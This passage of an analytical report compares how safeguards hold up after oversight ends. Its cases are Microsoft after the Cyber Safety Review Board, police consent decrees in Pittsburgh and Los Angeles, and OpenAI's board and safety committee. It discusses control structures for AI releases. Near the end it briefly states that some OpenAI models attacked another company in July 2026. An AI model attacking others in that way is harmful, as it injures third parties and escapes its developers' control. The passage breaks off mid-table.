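- Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it replaced the keys for consumer accounts by hand, and it stopped doing so altogether that year after the manual process was linked to a major cloud outage. It had no automatic alert to warn staff that a key was getting old.
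- The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. A flaw in the way Microsoft's software checked tokens meant that it also opened the accounts of companies and government departments.
- Microsoft did not notice the forged tokens. The State Department noticed unusual activity in its email systems on 15 June, and the next day it received warnings from an alert that its own staff had written. The alert used detailed records that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid extra.

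Microsoft could not tell the review board how or when the hackers had stolen the key. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, but soon realised it had no evidence for an important part. It admitted this to the board in November but did not correct the published explanation until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

The board's report, published on 2 April 2024 (Claims Journal, 2024), concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and needed an overhaul. One reason was that other large cloud providers had protections Microsoft lacked. That comparison deserves some caution because the board relied partly on those competitors' accounts of their own systems. But the board learned about the abandoned key replacements from Microsoft itself.

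### Whether the 2014 break-up was to blame

The review board quoted Gates's instruction to put security before features and concluded that Microsoft "has drifted away from this ethos". The board did not mention the 2014 reorganisation that broke up Trustworthy Computing. It blamed later decisions, such as the one to stop replacing keys in 2021, and Microsoft's failure to give enough priority to rebuilding old systems.

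The timing is also evidence against blaming the break-up. Microsoft had designed its consumer login system more than 20 years before the report, and the system had never replaced its keys automatically. This weakness therefore existed for most of the time that Trustworthy Computing was a separate group. In 2009 hackers attacked the login systems of Google and other companies, a clear warning to the whole industry. The board found that all the other major cloud providers had worked to address the threat, but that Microsoft had not done enough. Trustworthy Computing was still intact for the first five years after that warning.

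The reorganisation could still have contributed. A strong central team might have objected when Microsoft stopped replacing keys, or insisted on a date for resuming. The board did not report whom Microsoft consulted or whether anyone objected, so this is speculation.

The decision also shows that the original reform gave staff no rule for choosing between security and availability. Gates had told employees to choose security over features, but he had also promised customers that Microsoft's products would always be available. Replacing keys by hand could cause an outage, so staff who stopped doing it may have believed they were protecting customers.

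Microsoft's practice in this area may not have declined at all. The board compared a 2002 statement of intent with the company's conduct around 2023. It would have needed evidence that Microsoft had once managed these keys well to show a decline. The SDL was also mainly a process for writing software, whereas several of the failures concerned running a service. The token-checking flaw is the exception, since threat modelling should help engineers catch that kind of mistake.

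### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its next large reform, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, after the intrusion but before the review board reported. The review board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to oversee the work themselves and to publish a plan with deadlines. It also suggested that Microsoft consider giving new features lower priority until security had substantially improved.

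In May 2024 Microsoft expanded the initiative by putting deputy chief information security officers in its product groups and tying part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. The deputies resemble the advisers in the original SDL, but they are senior managers with continuing responsibility for part of the company. Their usefulness will depend on whether they can delay a product when its managers want to release it.

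Linking pay to security could help with the capability trap, in which managers get immediate credit for cutting work whose value appears later. An executive who cuts security work might now lose some pay. But this only works if the company measures security well, because executives may otherwise concentrate on whatever improves the score. Microsoft has similarly given every employee a security priority that counts in performance reviews, according to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative*.

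The company has published regular progress reports:

| Date | What Microsoft reported |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Work equivalent to 34,000 engineers for 11 months |
| February 2026 | A team equivalent to 35,000 engineers, and more than 50 new ways of detecting attacks |
| July 2026 | Three objectives at their target, three nearly complete and twelve with significant progress |

The first figure comes from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), the second row from a Portuguese press release by Microsoft (2026) and the last from Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). The April 2025 report covered 28 objectives, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). If the total has not changed, the July 2026 summary gives no result for ten of them, and more than two and a half years after the initiative began, only three were finished.

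Replacing old login systems across a company of this size takes years, so slow progress is not necessarily a bad sign. A bigger problem is that Microsoft sets the objectives and decides when it has met them. The number of engineers also measures effort, so customers learn less about their safety from it than from the simple count of security bulletins that Lipner and Howard used in 2005.

Microsoft has described the initiative as the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected an earlier version of this claim because Microsoft had stopped developing its main products in 2002 but had not done so this time. The article also said that the publicity came while Microsoft was rushing to add AI everywhere, but that the company seemed sincere about improving. A complete halt would be harder now than in 2002 because customers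 depend on cloud services that need constant maintenance. But Microsoft could maintain those services while delaying new features, and a list of the delayed features would be better evidence of its priorities than the size of the project.

The initiative has also continued through a change of leader. Charlie Bell ran Microsoft Security when the November 2025 report came out (Chambers, *Microsoft makes ‘steady progress’ with Secure Future Initiative*). Hayete Gallot replaced him in February 2026, and he moved to a job focused on engineering quality. The next progress report appeared five months later, which is too soon to know whether the new leadership will change the work.

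### The dismissal of the review board

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board had been investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

The Cyber Safety Review Board reviewed particular incidents rather than inspecting Microsoft regularly, and it relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. It could question Microsoft's staff, compare their answers with those of customers and competitors, and publish what it found. Microsoft corrected its public explanation of the stolen key after the board asked about it, and the board's questions probably hastened the correction. Without the members who conducted that review, the same group could not return to check whether Microsoft had carried out its recommendations.

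The board had also proposed a check that would not depend on another intrusion. Every year, the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would ask the major cloud providers which protections they were using, and publish the results along with the names of any companies that refused to answer.

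## Police reforms in Pittsburgh and Los Angeles after court supervision ended

The Cyber Safety Review Board examined one intrusion at Microsoft and could only recommend changes. American courts have more power over police departments. A judge can enforce a list of reforms, and a monitor can check on them every few months for years, until the judge ends the supervision. Pittsburgh and Los Angeles both went through this process and later changed their police chiefs.

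### How a consent decree works

In 1994 Congress allowed the US Justice Department to sue police departments that had a "pattern or practice" of violating people's rights. *Evaluating and Improving Structural Reform in Police Departments* (Harmon, 2017) traces the law to frustration with prosecutions and private lawsuits, which sometimes succeeded but did not seem to change how departments worked.

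Most cities settle instead of going to trial. Many settlements are *consent decrees*, agreements that a federal court can enforce. A decree lists the changes the department must make and usually provides for an independent monitor, who reports to the judge. Chanin (2015), in *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform*, explains that a department typically has to be 95 per cent compliant for at least two years before the court releases it. In Pittsburgh, for example, the monitor found that 15 of 55 completed complaint cases fell short, a failure rate of 27 per cent when the limit was 5 per cent.

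These tests mostly measure whether a department follows its new procedures, so Chanin wanted monitors to set goals for results as well.

### Pittsburgh's new systems

Pittsburgh became the first city to sign such a decree in April 1997. The Justice Department had accused its police of excessive force, false arrests and improper searches, and its managers of failing to supervise and discipline officers. The reform created several internal checks:

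- An early-warning system called PARS recorded 18 kinds of information about each officer, including complaints, uses of force, searches and sick leave. It flagged officers who passed a set threshold or differed sharply from colleagues in similar jobs.
- Officers had to report every use of force, search and traffic stop, and headquarters reviewed the reports as well as local supervisors.
- At quarterly meetings called COMPSTAR, commanders had to tell the chief what they were doing about the officers whom PARS had flagged.
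- The Office of Municipal Investigations, which handled complaints against city employees, had to accept anonymous complaints and investigate them thoroughly.
- All officers received annual training in ethics, cultural diversity and calming confrontations.

The decree, as published by the U.S. Department of Justice, gave the city twelve months to get the early-warning system working. The police added the COMPSTAR meetings themselves. The system's flags help only if somebody acts on them, and they can mislead. An officer who issues far more summonses than his colleagues, for example, may be on an assignment that requires it. At the meetings, commanders could explain such cases, and the chief could object if they had not been checking on the other flagged officers.

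The court lifted most of the decree in September 2002, a few months after its five-year minimum term ended, but kept the complaints office under supervision because of a backlog of about 380 cases.

### The first year without a police monitor

*Can Federal Intervention Bring Lasting Improvement in Local Policing?* (Davis, Henderson and Ortiz, 2005) reports a study that followed the Pittsburgh police for a year from March 2003. The three researchers worked for the Vera Institute of Justice, a research organisation that had also studied the last year of the decree. They watched meetings and inspections, interviewed officials and community leaders, and surveyed officers and residents.

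The Pittsburgh police had just gone through a severe reorganisation. Because of a budget crisis, the city planned to cut the force from 1,175 officers to 915. In 2003 it laid off more than 100 officers and merged two of its six police districts. The city later rehired most of the laid-off officers, but the crisis could easily have given managers a reason to drop the new paperwork.

Pittsburgh's police department kept using PARS, its system for tracking officers' performance, after court supervision ended. Supervisors still had to check PARS daily, the chief still questioned commanders at COMPSTAR meetings, and the department was adding new kinds of information to the system. It replaced outside trainers with its own staff but continued the compulsory courses. It also set up an inspection unit that copied the monitor's methods, including a detailed check of about a fifth of the personnel files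 in each district. The unit found problems, such as too few field checks on officers under supervision.

The inspection unit was meant to bring the monitor's work into the police department, but it lacked the monitor's independence. The unit consisted of an assistant chief and two lieutenants who reported to the deputy chief, whereas the monitor had reported to a federal judge.

Davis and colleagues concluded that the reforms remained "in full force". This is good evidence that a reform can survive job cuts and a merger of districts, but weaker evidence that Pittsburgh could keep up the reforms without outside oversight, because the monitor was still auditing the complaints office every quarter. Robert McNeilly, who had led the reforms, was also still chief. The Justice Department funded the study and had an interest in showing that its decrees worked.

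The researchers also found problems that could weaken the reform later. They received completed questionnaires from 129 officers, and only seven refused to take part. Fifty-four per cent said the reforms had increased accountability, but about three-quarters said the reforms had made officers less proactive. Many resented the city for signing the decree, which the police union had opposed and had no part in negotiating. A group of nine African-American officers was more positive, partly because they thought white officers now faced the same discipline as they did.

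Outsiders also lost much of their information about the police. The monitor's reports had included figures on force, searches and traffic stops. When a civic group asked for such figures in March 2003, the city gave it only limited data on complaints and, by the group's account, said the rest was "off the table". Residents would therefore have found it harder to notice if the police had started using more force.

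### After Chief McNeilly

McNeilly had been chief since April 1996. In January 2006, a new mayor, Bob O'Connor, appointed a new chief to replace him. McNeilly offered to stay for a while to help his successor and discuss the decree. O'Connor's spokesperson replied that the work done under the decree was a matter of public record and that the new chief was more than qualified to continue it.

A public record lists what a department did but does not necessarily explain how a chief decides which excuses to accept at a COMPSTAR meeting. O'Connor's successor, Luke Ravenstahl, became acting mayor that September and soon had his own chief, Nathan Harper.

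Chanin found that officers used force an average of 1,033 times a year from 2003 to 2005, and 1,427 times a year from 2006 to 2012, an increase of 38 per cent. The city's crime rates were falling, so rising crime does not explain the increase. The city's independent Citizen Police Review Board also recorded more allegations, with an average of 556 a year while the decree was in force and 822 a year in the six years afterwards.

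The rise in complaints began before McNeilly left, so replacing him cannot be the only cause. Voters created the review board in 1997 and its figures began in 1998, so some of the increase may have come from residents learning that it existed. Chanin also reported that disciplinary action fell after the decree, but Davis and colleagues found that it had fallen during the decree too, and fewer punishments can mean either better behaviour or weaker supervision.

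Even the figures on force are uncertain. PublicSource, a Pittsburgh news organisation, cited a count by Frontline and The Washington Post of 1,900 uses of force in 2005 and 2,727 in 2013. The Vera study's quarterly figures for 2003 add up to 1,092. If the 2003 and 2005 totals were counted the same way as Chanin's average, the police would have used force only about 107 times in 2004, which is not believable, so the sources must be counting differently. Both series still show an increase.

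Complaints in Pittsburgh's newer count fell from 126 in 2006 to 48 in 2014. Experts suggested that residents might have stopped believing that anyone would deal with their complaints. Someone assessing Pittsburgh by complaints alone could reach opposite conclusions depending on which agency's figures they used.

The review board itself came under pressure after police arrested several hundred protesters during the G-20 summit in Pittsburgh in September 2009. When the board tried to investigate, Mayor Ravenstahl's office went to court to withhold documents from it. After his office lost an early ruling, Ravenstahl replaced five of the board's seven members. One city councillor thought he was trying to bypass the board or destroy it. The replacements count as a purge as the term is used here, whatever his motive.

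Harper later went to prison for 18 months over a scheme to divert city money. By 2014 another mayor, Bill Peduto, was warning that the police were close to a second consent decree.

These events reflect poorly on the reform, but some are weaker evidence against it than others. The decree did not focus on policing protests, and an early-warning system for patrol officers was unlikely to catch a corrupt chief. Chanin measured results and public crises, not whether commanders still held their quarterly meetings, so the systems may have decayed or may have continued under leaders who paid less attention to them.

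The timing also makes the causes hard to separate. PublicSource dates the end of federal oversight to 2005, presumably including oversight of the complaints office. The last outside supervision therefore ended within about a year of the reforming chief's departure.

### Washington and Cincinnati

Chanin compared Pittsburgh with two cities that made their reforms under a memorandum of agreement instead of a consent decree. Each of those cities also had a monitor.

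| | Pittsburgh | Washington | Cincinnati |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal supervision | 1997–2002 | 2001–2008 | 2002–2007 |
| Use of force | 38% higher in 2006–2012 than in 2003–2005 | Fell in 2008 and 2009, then rose by 23% in 2012 | 46% lower in 2012 than in 2002 |
| Complaints | 48% more allegations a year after supervision | 1,259 allegations in 2009, up from 771 in 2007 | 56 allegations of excessive force in 2012, 36% fewer than in 2006 |

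Cincinnati is the clearest success. Complaints about its police fell even though the reform let residents complain without going to a police station. The evidence from Washington is mixed. Excluding protest cases, payments for lawsuits over police use of force fell, but police arrested more than 90 of the city's officers between 2009 and 2012.

Cincinnati may have succeeded partly because its police also made a separate agreement with community groups and the local police union, which covered crime control and community relations as well as the use of force. In Pittsburgh the union had fought the decree, and Davis and colleagues had warned that the reform still needed the support of white officers and black residents. The contrast gives some support to this explanation, but the three cities differ in too many ways to establish the cause, and Chanin made no causal claims.

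The sample may also be unusual. Of the 24 departments that entered formal reform between 1994 and 2008, 11 had reached compliance, and only these three were willing or able to provide the data. Some of the others may have kept poor records, but a department whose performance had deteriorated would have had a reason to refuse, so the full group could have done worse than these three.

Chanin thought the sudden end of supervision was itself harmful, because it signalled to departments that they had changed enough. He recommended periodic outside checks after a decree ends. Such checks would also address the decay that Anand and his colleagues found between inspections of drug plants.

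### A weakened complaints rule in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) came under federal supervision after the Rampart scandal, which involved crimes by officers in an anti-gang squad. The city agreed to a consent decree in 2000, which took effect on 15 June 2001 with the investigations company Kroll as monitor. The decree required better records of street stops, formal rules on the use of force and an early-warning system, later called TEAMS II. The LAPD also had to publish reports on its website twice a year, according to the decree's text from the U.S. Department of Justice. Pittsburgh's residents had no similar source of regular figures after their monitor left.

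The department introduced one important safeguard before the decree. In 1998 it began investigating every complaint against an officer, and punishments became much more common. Prendergast (2021), in *Drive and Wave*, found that officers responded by avoiding work that could get them into trouble, which they called "drive and wave". Arrests per reported crime fell by 40 per cent by 2002.

In November 2002 the decree's monitor recommended changing the complaints procedure because of a backlog. Five days later, commanding officers gained the power to dismiss complaints they considered frivolous. From 2003 the department upheld far fewer complaints and punished officers less often, even when an investigation found against them. By 2006 arrest rates had returned to their 1998 level. Street stops rose by 70 per cent, and the use of force relative to crime was 35 per cent higher in 2003–2006 than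 in 2001–2002.

The department made this change under court supervision, and the monitor had suggested it because investigators could not keep up. The department did not publicise the change, so many people believed that officers had become more accountable. Unlike decay, the change was deliberate, but it was not made openly as a formal reversal would be.

Prendergast used a simple model to explain why officers might withdraw. An officer who does not intend to use excessive force will deal with a suspect, instead of driving past, if

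p × r + V ≥ c + (1 − φ) × S

Here p is how much stepping in raises the chance of an arrest, r is how much the officer values an arrest, and c is the effort of stepping in. V is his expected punishment for ignoring a crime, and S is his expected punishment if the encounter turns violent. The chance that it turns violent against his intentions is 1 − φ.

Making it easier for suspects to complain discourages excessive force, but it also makes lawful police work riskier for officers. Making it easier for victims to complain about inaction encourages officers to act. Prendergast argued that the 1998 rule increased the pressure from suspects' complaints much more than the pressure from victims' complaints. If he is right, the original reform created some of the resistance that later made weakening it attractive.

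The study's main strength is its comparison with the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, which had different complaint rules. The department's arrest rate barely changed, even at stations surrounded by LAPD territory, so a citywide change in crime is an unlikely explanation. But William Bratton became chief of the LAPD in 2002 and made reducing crime a priority, which may have caused some of the later rise in stops and arrests. The figures on force begin only after the decree took effect, so they cannot show how officers behaved before 1998.

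### The Harvard study and the end of the decree

In *Policing Los Angeles Under a Consent Decree*, Stone, Foglesong and Cole (2009) gave a more favourable picture of the same department. The Harvard researchers spent hundreds of hours observing the police, analysed their records, and surveyed residents, officers and people the LAPD had recently arrested. They found that 83 per cent of residents thought the police were doing a good or excellent job. The use of serious force had fallen every year since 2004.

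This may be consistent with Prendergast's finding. He measured force relative to crime up to 2006, whereas the Harvard figure covers only serious force and a later period. Crime was falling, so the police could use force less often overall but more often per crime.

Stone and colleagues found no sign that officers had withdrawn from their work since 2002. Stops had doubled, and a higher proportion of them led to an arrest. But according to Prendergast, the withdrawal happened earlier and ended when the department relaxed its complaints rule, so a comparison starting in 2002 would not show it.

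Satisfaction was also uneven. More than two-thirds of black and Hispanic residents rated the police as good or excellent, but 10 per cent of black residents said almost none of the officers they met treated them and their families with respect.

Bratton had requested the study, and a private foundation that supports the department paid for it, according to Police Magazine's *Report Shows Gains by LAPD* (2009). NBC Los Angeles' *Study LAPD Capable of Improving* reported that he and other officials hoped it would help persuade a judge to end the decree. The researchers still included unflattering findings. But they assessed the department while it was still under supervision, and they said they could not tell whether the improvements would last after supervision ended.

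Los Angeles left its decree more gradually than Pittsburgh had. Under a transition agreement in July 2009, the court kept the power to extend federal oversight until the police had dealt with the remaining issues, including biased policing. Much of the monitoring passed to the Police Commission, a civilian board that oversees the department, and its inspector general. Bratton left that autumn, and a judge could still intervene for more than three years under the new chief, until court supervision ended in May 2013.

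There is little later evidence. A community survey reported by LAist found that nearly three-quarters of residents approved of the department's work. This result is not directly comparable with the 83 per cent figure because the two surveys asked different questions. Only 48 per cent of African Americans considered officers honest and trustworthy, compared with 74 per cent of white residents.

Police Scorecard, which compiles data on American police, counted 14,794 civilian complaints against the LAPD from 2016 to 2021. The department upheld 4 per cent of all complaints and 0 per cent, after rounding, of the 3,046 about discrimination. Many of the discrimination complaints may have lacked evidence, but a rate that low over six years should have prompted someone to check how the department investigated them.

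In 2021, at the city council's request, the Los Angeles Police Commission sent the council charts showing which past reforms the police had carried out, including those in the 2001 decree (Los Angeles Board of Police Commissioners, *Police Commission Advisory Committee Comprehensive Review of Past Police Reform Recommendations*, 2021). A list of completed reforms would help an outsider find a missing rule, but it might not reveal a change like the one in 2002, when the complaints procedure stayed in place but became much weaker.

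### Comparing crime across cities

Critics of consent decrees argue that they make cities less safe, which would give local leaders a reason to abandon the reforms. The Peace Officers Research Association of California, which represents police officers, made this case in *Evaluating Police Consent Decrees* (2026). It compared average crime in the three years before and after decrees in Seattle, New Orleans, Albuquerque and Cleveland, leaving out the year in which each decree began. Of the eight figures for violent and property crime, seven rose by between 6.9 and 34.4 per cent, and the other fell by 21 per cent.

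The association blamed the decrees for discouraging stops, arrests and searches. That is plausible given what happened in Los Angeles before 2003, but a before-and-after comparison cannot establish it. Violent crime rose across the United States in 2015 and 2016, and the later period for each of the four cities includes at least one of those years. Prendergast's comparison with neighbouring police stations is more convincing, although it covers only one city. The association's figures also measure crime, not misconduct, and cover the first years of each decree, so they do not show whether reforms last after supervision ends.

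### Federal withdrawal in 2025

On 21 May 2025 the Justice Department announced that it was dropping its cases against the police in Louisville and Minneapolis. Both cities had agreed to consent decrees in the last weeks of the Biden administration, but judges had not yet approved them. The department also closed its investigations of the police in Phoenix, Trenton, Memphis, Mount Vernon and Oklahoma City and of the Louisiana State Police, and withdrew its findings that they had violated people's rights. It argued that the decrees would have taken control of policing away from local communities.

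The federal government formally reversed its position, but this did not require the cities to abandon their plans. Minneapolis's mayor, Jacob Frey, said the city would carry out the reforms in its decree anyway. The city also had a separate agreement with the Minnesota Department of Human Rights, which the federal government could not cancel. A state court could enforce that agreement, and an independent evaluator was already checking compliance.

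Louisville had no such agreement with its state. Its mayor, Craig Greenberg, published a local reform plan based partly on the abandoned decree and promised to hire an independent monitor. The monitor can inspect files and publish findings much as a court's monitor would, but the arrangement is voluntary, and a later mayor could decide not to renew the contract.

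## OpenAI's board and its safety committee after November 2023

The board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, which seemed a much firmer safeguard than Louisville's voluntary police monitor. The board used that power in November 2023, but the chief executive returned within five days and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left.

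### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money and limited investors' profits from it. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and could replace its chief executive. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

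The directors' legal duty was to the mission, so in principle they could act against the investors' interests. By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

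### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as the board's chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day.

Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of former employees and legal advocates, cites a Reuters report that some investors considered suing the board. On Monday, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever had played a key role in the dismissal, but he signed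 the letter and supported Altman's return, according to ABC 17 News' *OpenAI announces new safety board after employee revolt*.

OpenAI announced on 21 November that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. The board was OpenAI's highest authority on safety, and three of its members lost their seats at once. This was therefore a purge in the sense used here, even if many employees were mainly worried about their jobs.

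### Why the board could not make its decision last

The directors could dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his replacement. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, which already had rights to use OpenAI's technology, the board would have controlled a company that could do very little. Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion.

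The board made its position worse by explaining so little. Employees who cared about safety and might have supported the directors had no evidence to weigh against Altman's popularity. The directors also appointed two interim chief executives in three days, which suggests they had not prepared for the reaction.

Critics thought the board had misused its power. In their letter, employees accused the directors of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI and said the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A charity whose purpose is to protect humanity from dangerous AI could serve that purpose by letting its company be destroyed, but the directors had not shown that OpenAI was in that situation.

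The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate and published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct did not require his removal. Altman then rejoined the board. These findings support much of the criticism of the old board, but the people who replaced the old directors commissioned the review and did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check it.

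It is also unclear whether the dispute was about safety. TechCentral reported that Altman was dismissed after he and Sutskever clashed over the pace of product development and how to limit harm, but WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause the dismissal. Toner later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024). If so, the directors could have had a safety-related reason to act even if no particular product worried them, because a board cannot stop a release it does not know about.

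### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, shortly after closing a team that worked on the long-term risks of AI. It asked the committee to spend 90 days reviewing the company's safeguards and then make recommendations to the full board. Six of the committee's nine members, including Altman, were employees.

Critics quickly objected that company insiders dominated the committee, as IT Brew's *OpenAI's new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) reported. Insiders know where the technical problems are, but a committee that included the chief executive could hardly check him independently. It also had no power to stop a release itself.

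In September 2024, OpenAI made its safety committee an independent oversight body of the board, according to the company's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* lists the other members as D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. Altman left the committee but remained on the full board.

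The committee could now delay the release of a major model until OpenAI resolved its safety concerns, as OpenAI (2025) confirmed in an update on its voluntary commitments. This form of stop authority should be easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive, because directors can delay one product for a month without asking staff to accept a new leader. A long delay to an important product could still provoke the same opposition.

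### The attorneys general's conditions

The committee's future soon became uncertain. Altman's removal and return had started an effort to restructure the company, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity without control over the company.

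OpenAI needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it was based. Both oversee charities. OpenAI dropped the plan for a separate charity in May 2025, and in October the two officials agreed not to oppose the restructuring if OpenAI met certain conditions. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI include these terms:

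- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The safety committee remains part of the nonprofit. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors get.
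- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

According to the California agreement, the committee already had the power to halt a release, so the conditions mainly made that power harder to remove. OpenAI must tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, and a court in San Francisco can settle disputes. The agreement continues until OpenAI and the attorney general both agree in writing to end it, whereas the police decrees end after a period of compliance.

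The agreement entitles California to notice of a change to the committee's authority but does not require the attorney general's consent. OpenAI must pay for outside experts when the attorney general reviews major corporate changes, such as a change of control, but not for experts who could judge whether a new model is safe. The committee's detailed powers come from a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which Not For Private Gain described as non-public and asked OpenAI to disclose.

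### Members and advisers in 2026

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee, which Kolter still chaired. Christiano had led research at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and later founded an independent research organisation. The Foundation did not name the other members in its announcement, so the list from September 2024 may be out of date.

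Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment appears to meet another condition set by the attorneys general, who gave OpenAI a year to have at least two nonprofit directors who were not also directors of the company. He was appointed about seven weeks before the deadline.

Christiano is also a convincing choice as an independent voice. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that people should judge AI companies by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. He also kept his post as an adviser at the US government's AI testing centre, where he must stay out of matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models.

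OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also has a role in safety oversight, at least on paper. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for managing severe risks, the group reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations to management. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides, and the safety committee oversees the process.

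If the group finds that a model is below the threshold for a dangerous capability and management approves its release, the safety committee could still insist on more testing. But the committee would probably rely on evidence that the group and other employees had prepared, so the quality of its decision would depend on people who report to management.

Much less is known about the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, addressed the Council and the other two bodies as holders of "oversight responsibility for safety". They did not describe the Council's members or powers. The California agreement gives the Council no role, and the Mission & Strategy Committee that it mentions is a committee of the nonprofit's board. Until OpenAI's rules show otherwise, it would be unwise to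 count the Council as a check on releases.

### Which safeguards became stronger

The table compares the board's powers in November 2023 with the arrangement since October 2025. It is based on the two states' terms and Not For Private Gain's analysis.

| Safeguard | November 2023 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the chief executive | The nonprofit's board could do this directly | The nonprofit can replace the company's directors, who oversee the chief executive |
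| Putting the mission before profit | Required for all decisions | Required only for safety and security decisions |
| Stopping a release | A power of the full board | A power of a dedicated committee, protected by agreements with two states |
| Oversight by attorneys general | General powers over charities | Those powers plus specific terms and regular meetings |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right for the nonprofit |

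The authority to stop a release is stronger than before. Kolter's access to the company's board meetings also makes him less likely to learn about a release from social media. But the agreements guarantee him only the information that the company's directors receive, so he could still miss a problem that managers had not reported to the directors.

OpenAI's regular meetings with California's attorney general come close to outside verification. Senior company officials must be available every three months, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI cannot dismiss the attorney general the way the federal government dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board. But the meetings are a limited safety check, because the attorney general's staff have no stated right to run their own tests on models.

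The nonprofit has less control over commercial decisions than it used to. A decision to lobby against a safety law, for example, may fall outside the rule that puts the mission first. Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. The nonprofit owned 26 per cent of the shares after the restructuring. If every share carries one vote, the holders of about 90 per cent of the other shares would have to vote to remove a director the nonprofit wanted to keep. That makes removal difficult, but the nonprofit's stake could shrink as the company issues more shares.

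Overlapping membership is probably a bigger weakness. In November 2025 every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of the company. These shared directors therefore had to supervise themselves and remember which duties applied at each meeting. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The dismissal of Altman is arguably a counterexample, but its failure supports Weissman's broader point.

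The nonprofit also has a financial reason to favour speed, because it will receive additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this incentive could bias the committee's decisions about releases.

There is no publicly known case of the committee delaying a release. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's work ranged from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that could harm people's mental health. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. OpenAI paused some training and held back a model in 2026, but there is no clear evidence that the committee ordered either step.

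The committee had the final say on releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced public model, in September 2026, according to a Ukrainian-language report by Сизов (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. Its approval does not show how carefully the members examined the model or whether they first asked for changes. Secrecy may encourage franker discussions and protect security details, but outsiders cannot tell what it means that no delays are known.

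The committee also needs enough staff to form its own view. Not For Private Gain argued that part-time directors could not effectively oversee a company with thousands of employees, and called for full-time staff and expert consultants. It also called on the attorneys general to require that the committee's decisions be recorded in writing as they were made. The California agreement includes neither requirement.

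## OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2026

Since 2024 OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised the employees whose evidence its safety committee relies on. It closed three teams that worked on the long-term risks of AI, reportedly closed a fourth, and put its safety staff under an executive also responsible for research. In July 2026, during these changes, some of its models attacked another company.

### The four teams

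| | Superalignment | AGI Readiness | Mission Alignment | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
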